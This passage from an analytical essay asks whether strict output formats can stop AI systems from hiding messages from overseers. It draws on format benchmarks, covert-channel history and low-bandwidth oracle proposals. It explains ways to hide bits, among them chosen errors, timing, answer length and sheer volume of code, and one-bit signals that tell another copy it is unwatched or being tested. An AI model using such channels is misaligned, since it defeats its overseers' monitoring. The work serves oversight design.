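*The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) suggests that validity reveals little about content. All 21 models produced valid JSON more than 84% of the time, but none got more than 80.4% of the values right. When mistakes are this common, a sender could hide a message by choosing which values to get wrong. If a fifth of the values are wrong and nobody can predict which, the pattern of right and wrong values has 0.72 bits of entropy per value. A receiver who knew the right values could read the message in that pattern, while an overseer would see only the usual number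 of mistakes.

Enforcement is also imperfect. In a smaller test on three models, between 81% and 96% of records were valid with the schema enforced. For GPT-5.4, the share of valid records was lower with enforcement than without it. *ExtractBench* reports that each provider's enforcement accepts only some JSON schema features. For company filings with a 369-field schema, no outputs were valid even with enforcement.

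An overseer can deal with most of this when records are small. The grammar can require one order of keys, forbid optional spaces and list every permitted value, so that the same content always has only one valid form. A separate program can check the result and block anything invalid. Enforcement is much less convincing for large records and for fields that must contain free text.

### The cost to the work

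The case for strict formats depends partly on whether they make the work worse. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested ten models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles. The models answered either in free text or in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX, without a separate reasoning stage. The table shows average accuracy in free text and the change, in percentage points, when the prompt asked for a format and when software also enforced it.

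| Model | Free text | Format requested | Format enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 42.9% | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2% | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5-nano | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
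| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

All six open models, the first six in the table, lost accuracy. Most of the loss came from asking for a format, which makes a model solve the problem and produce the right structure at the same time. Three of the four closed models lost no accuracy when the prompt asked for a format without enforcing it, so the problem may be disappearing. GPT-5.4-nano did very badly with enforced XML, Markdown and LaTeX, but enforced JSON changed its scores on the three tests by only −2.0, +2.2 and +4.4 points.

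Format restrictions hurt writing more than problem-solving. When five models had to write in LaTeX, their quality scores fell by 5 to 16 points out of 100. The scores hardly changed when Lee and colleagues removed the LaTeX commands before another model judged the text, so the judge was not simply reacting to the commands.

Researchers disagree about whether enforcement does any damage of its own. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that it doesn't if the prompt and the model's reasoning stay the same and the correct answer is valid. The probability of the correct answer then becomes

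P′(correct) = P(correct) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T),

with one Z for each of the answer's T tokens. No Z is larger than 1, so the probability can only rise or stay the same. In the loan example, the probability of "true" rose from 0.5 to 0.71. If the grammar excludes the correct answer, its probability falls to zero.

In experiments with matching prompts and formats, Nguyen and colleagues found that enforcing the output format maintained or improved accuracy, with gains of up to 17.4%. In one task, which was to join the last letters of several names, Qwen3.5-9B reasoned freely before a second model extracted the answer. Enforcing the format of that answer raised accuracy from 86.8% to 89.9%.

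*Inference for Reasoning Models* instead reports that enforcement lowered scores by 1.2 percentage points with Qwen3-8B, 4.4 with gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 with Llama-3.1-8B. The proof doesn't cover cases where the grammar changes the reasoning as well as the answer, which may explain some of the difference. An operator would have to test the exact model and format before relying on either result.

These experiments also make strict formats look better than they would under real oversight, because a JSON record or a LaTeX document can contain a whole essay. Formats that leave room for only a few bits are much more restrictive. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Banerjee and colleagues that a model loses some of its ability to solve problems if it has to answer in a finite format without room to reason.

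The best remedy for lost accuracy brings back the free prose that the overseer wanted to avoid. Lee and colleagues recovered most of the loss by letting models reason or answer freely and then put the result into the required format. With LaTeX, this reduced the loss in writing quality to between 0.5 and 7 points.

If the overseer withholds the reasoning and releases only the final record, an outsider receives at most log₂ N bits, although the model can still leave messages for itself. Strict formats seem practical for tasks with short answers, such as sorting complaints, extracting dates or approving payments. They don't work for letters, legal opinions or software, where the user needs the full text.

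### Making up the loss elsewhere

A format rule limits the number of hidden bits per token, but a sender can compensate by writing more. Suppose code has 0.05 bits of entropy per token, slightly less than the lowest rate measured earlier, and an essay has 1 bit per token. A 500-token essay can then hold at most 500 hidden bits, while a million tokens of code can hold up to 50,000. The code matches the essay's capacity at 10,000 tokens, or very roughly a thousand lines.

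Both figures are upper limits for a sender with an encoding program, and a model working unaided would hide much less. Even so, they show that a rule about formats also needs a limit on volume. If the overseer allowed 500 hidden bits in total, the system could write up to 10,000 tokens of code. That may be enough for a system that answers occasional questions, but a programming agent could write that much in one task.

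A sender can also use signals outside the text. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data and wants to stop it from passing the data to the program's owner. The program could hide data in the bill, which the owner has to receive. A strict format for bills would reduce the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but Lampson thought eliminating it would take much more drastic measures.

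Even if the bill carried no hidden information, the program could send a signal by varying how heavily it used the computer, because another program on the same machine could detect the changes in speed. Lampson pointed out that a suitable code can make such a signal reliable however small the effect is, though the message may take a long time to send. He used the term "covert channels" for routes like this, which nobody intended for communication.

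An AI system that may only answer "yes" or "no" can hide information in similar ways. Its answer carries at most 1 bit. If it can also refuse, there are three outcomes, or 1.58 bits. If it can also choose among eight delays that the receiver can tell apart, there are 24 combinations, or 4.58 bits. If answers can vary in length, the length can carry more information. Encryption doesn't help much. DST Group, an Australian defence research organisation, recounts an early warning by Padlipsky and colleagues that the length and timing of encrypted messages can still carry information.

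Lampson's solution, which he called masking, was to let the customer decide everything the program puts into these channels. The customer would work out the bill from a published price list, and the operating system would slow the program down to an agreed pace. An AI overseer could likewise pad every answer to the same length, release answers at fixed times and replace each refusal with a standard answer. The standard answer would sometimes be wrong, which is a real drawback if the system had a good reason to refuse.

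People have long disagreed about how much such measures slow computers down. Lecture slides from Purdue University summarise a 1975 reply to Lampson by Steven Lipner, who thought that closing the covert channels would slow them down unreasonably. *The Rainbow Books*, a later series of US government guides to computer security, describes a method called fuzzy time, which randomises the relation between a program's clock and real time. It slowed one computer system by only 5% to 6%.

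Adding noise can be far more expensive in other cases. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, describe a database that makes a change only if every user with a copy of the data agrees. A user with access to secrets could send a 1 to an outsider by rejecting the outsider's change and a 0 by accepting it. The system can blur the signal by making each user reject changes at random with probability p. If 15 users have to agree, an honest change needs on average

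1 / (1 − p)¹⁵

attempts. At p = 0.1, the hidden channel's capacity falls from 1 bit per attempt to about 0.15, but honest users need nearly five attempts instead of one. Moskowitz and Kang preferred a device they called the pump, which stores messages on their way to the secret side and confirms receipt after a random delay. The delay follows the recent average, so it hides most of the timing information without slowing the system down. They still concluded that designers could never remove every covert channel from a practical high-security system.

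For AI systems, how much a fixed delay matters depends mostly on the number of steps. A person who asks one question will hardly mind waiting an extra five seconds, but an agent that makes 1,000 calls in a row would lose 83 minutes.

The claim that a sender can't make up the loss is therefore plausible for a system that gives a few short answers on a fixed schedule, but hard to defend for an agent that writes software all day and decides when to act. Overseers also have the most reason to worry about agents of that second kind.

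### How many bits are too many

The US Department of Defense had to decide how much leakage to tolerate when it wrote its 1985 criteria for secure computers, known as the Orange Book. *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, one of its chapters, gives three thresholds:

| Rate of the hidden channel | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Over 100 bits per second | Too high for a computer that anyone calls secure |
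| Under 1 bit per second | Acceptable in most settings |
| Over 1 bit in ten seconds | The system should be able to record its use, where possible |

The highest threshold was about the speed of many computer terminals at the time, on the reasoning that a computer is hardly secure if secrets can leave it as fast as ordinary output. The threshold of 1 bit per second was a compromise, because many slow channels were part of the basic design of computers and would have been expensive to remove.

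*The Rainbow Books* acknowledges that no specific policy justified the lower thresholds, and uses two examples to show why no single figure can suit every system. In the first, a computer holds 10,000 secret satellite images of about 2 million bits each. A hidden channel of 10,000 bits per second could leak 18 images an hour, less than 0.2% of the collection, which the guide considers a negligible threat. In the second, the secret is a 64-bit encryption key used for eight hours. A channel of 0.1 bits per second could leak it in under 11 minutes, so the guide suggests a limit of 0.002 bits per second so that the key expires before it fully leaks.

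The current US catalogue of security controls has no standard limit of this kind. Under the relevant entry, which CSF Tools' *SC-31* reproduces, organisations should look for possible covert channels and estimate the highest rate of each. This control isn't in the standard set for low-, moderate- or high-impact systems.

Moskowitz and Kang went further and argued that even an exact figure for capacity can mislead. Capacity is a long-run average, and a short message may arrive before the average means anything. In their example, a channel sends its first bit in one unit of time, the second in two, the third in four and so on, with each bit taking twice as long as the one before. After n bits, the average rate is

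n / (2ⁿ − 1),

which tends to zero, so the capacity is zero. But the channel delivers the first four bits without error in 15 units of time. Another channel might deliver 100 bits at once and nothing but noise from then on. Its capacity is also zero, though by then it may have leaked a password.

They proposed a "small message criterion" to use alongside capacity. The overseer decides what leak to tolerate by specifying the message's length, transmission time and accuracy. Accuracy matters because part of a secret can be enough. Someone who learns 200 bits of a 256-bit key has 2⁵⁶ possibilities left to try, and special-purpose machines could search that many in the 1990s.

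In 2002 Moskowitz, LiWu Chang and Richard Newman argued that capacity was the wrong measure for steganography. Unlike a covert channel, steganography fails if anyone notices the message, even if all the bits arrive. They proposed judging a method by its payload, detectability and robustness together. The definitions of undetectable and surviving capacity used here partly answer this objection, because they specify the observer and the editing that the message must survive. They don't measure how much harm a given number of bits can do.

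That depends on the secret. The table shows how much output is needed to leak three secrets of very different sizes, at the rates assumed above for prose and code and at the Orange Book's threshold of 1 bit per second.

| Secret | Yes/no answers | Tokens of prose | Tokens of code | Time at 1 bit per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-bit signal | 1 | 1 | 20 | 1 second |
| 256-bit key | 256 | 256 | 5,120 | 4 minutes |
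| One-gigabyte file | 8 billion | 8 billion | 160 billion | 250 years |

A format rule is a good defence for the large file, which might contain customer records or part of a model. Leaking it would be slow even in prose, and code makes it twenty times slower. Restricting output to code protects the key less, since a programming agent can easily write the 5,120 tokens needed to leak it in a day. The overseer could keep the key away from the system, or change it often. If at most 100 bits can leak in a day and the key changes daily, an attacker has at least 2¹⁵⁶ possibilities left, far too many to try.

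The next premise is that the bits a system can still hide under a format restriction are harmless. This is reasonable for bulk theft of data, but not for coordination between systems. No realistic format rule can stop a one-bit signal, and a system could use one bit to tell another copy of itself that nobody is watching, or which of two tasks is only a test. The signal is useful only to a receiver that already knows what it means and can act on it, so the overseer has to control what the receiver can do.

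### Oracles that choose from a list

The strictest format rule allows an AI system only to pick an answer from a list. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, call such a system a low-bandwidth oracle, where an oracle is an AI that can affect the world only by answering questions. They assume that the oracle is extremely intelligent, wants to escape human control and could do so by writing the right message. The designers therefore limit it to a list of answers that they are confident are safe.

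A reply chosen from a list of N answers carries at most log₂ N bits, including its open meaning and anything hidden. A choice among 32 answers carries at most 5 bits. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest that designers could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter ones. They don't explain how to calculate that length, which would presumably depend on who reads the message.

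Several safe answers can combine into a dangerous one. Suppose the designers trust any message of up to 5 bits, but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. Each half would be on the safe list, but nobody has checked all 1,024 combinations, and the two oracles could each supply half of a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider this safe only if people can verify and reward the first answer before they ask for the second.

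The same problem arises when one oracle answers many questions, so its reward must depend only on the current answer. An oracle whose reward depended on later events could spread a harmful message over a long series of replies. Lampson had a related rule that confined programs must keep no memory from one use to the next. Many current AI agents break both rules, since they keep notes and work towards goals that take many steps.

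Limiting an oracle to a short list of answers also doesn't protect against the effects of what the answer openly says. Suppose an oracle has to name the company, from a list of 100, whose shares will rise most next week. Its reply carries at most 6.6 bits. If investors read it and buy the shares, the price may rise because of the reply, in which case the oracle has chosen the outcome instead of predicting it. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider questions like this the worst to ask.

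One of their experiments simulates a market in which a company's profit is 70% of what it would have been without a public prediction, plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8 if the oracle predicts 6. Only a prediction of 10.5 would make itself come true, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. An oracle that learned from the results of its published predictions could settle on 10.5 and look perfectly accurate, even though the company would have earned 6 without a prediction.

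Armstrong and O'Rourke propose training the oracle only on occasions when nobody sees its prediction and a computer compares it with what happens. In the experiment, an oracle trained this way learned to predict the profits that companies would have had without its influence. Its answers may be long and detailed, but it no longer gains anything by steering events. This training makes the oracle safer by changing its incentives, which no limit on the number of bits can do.
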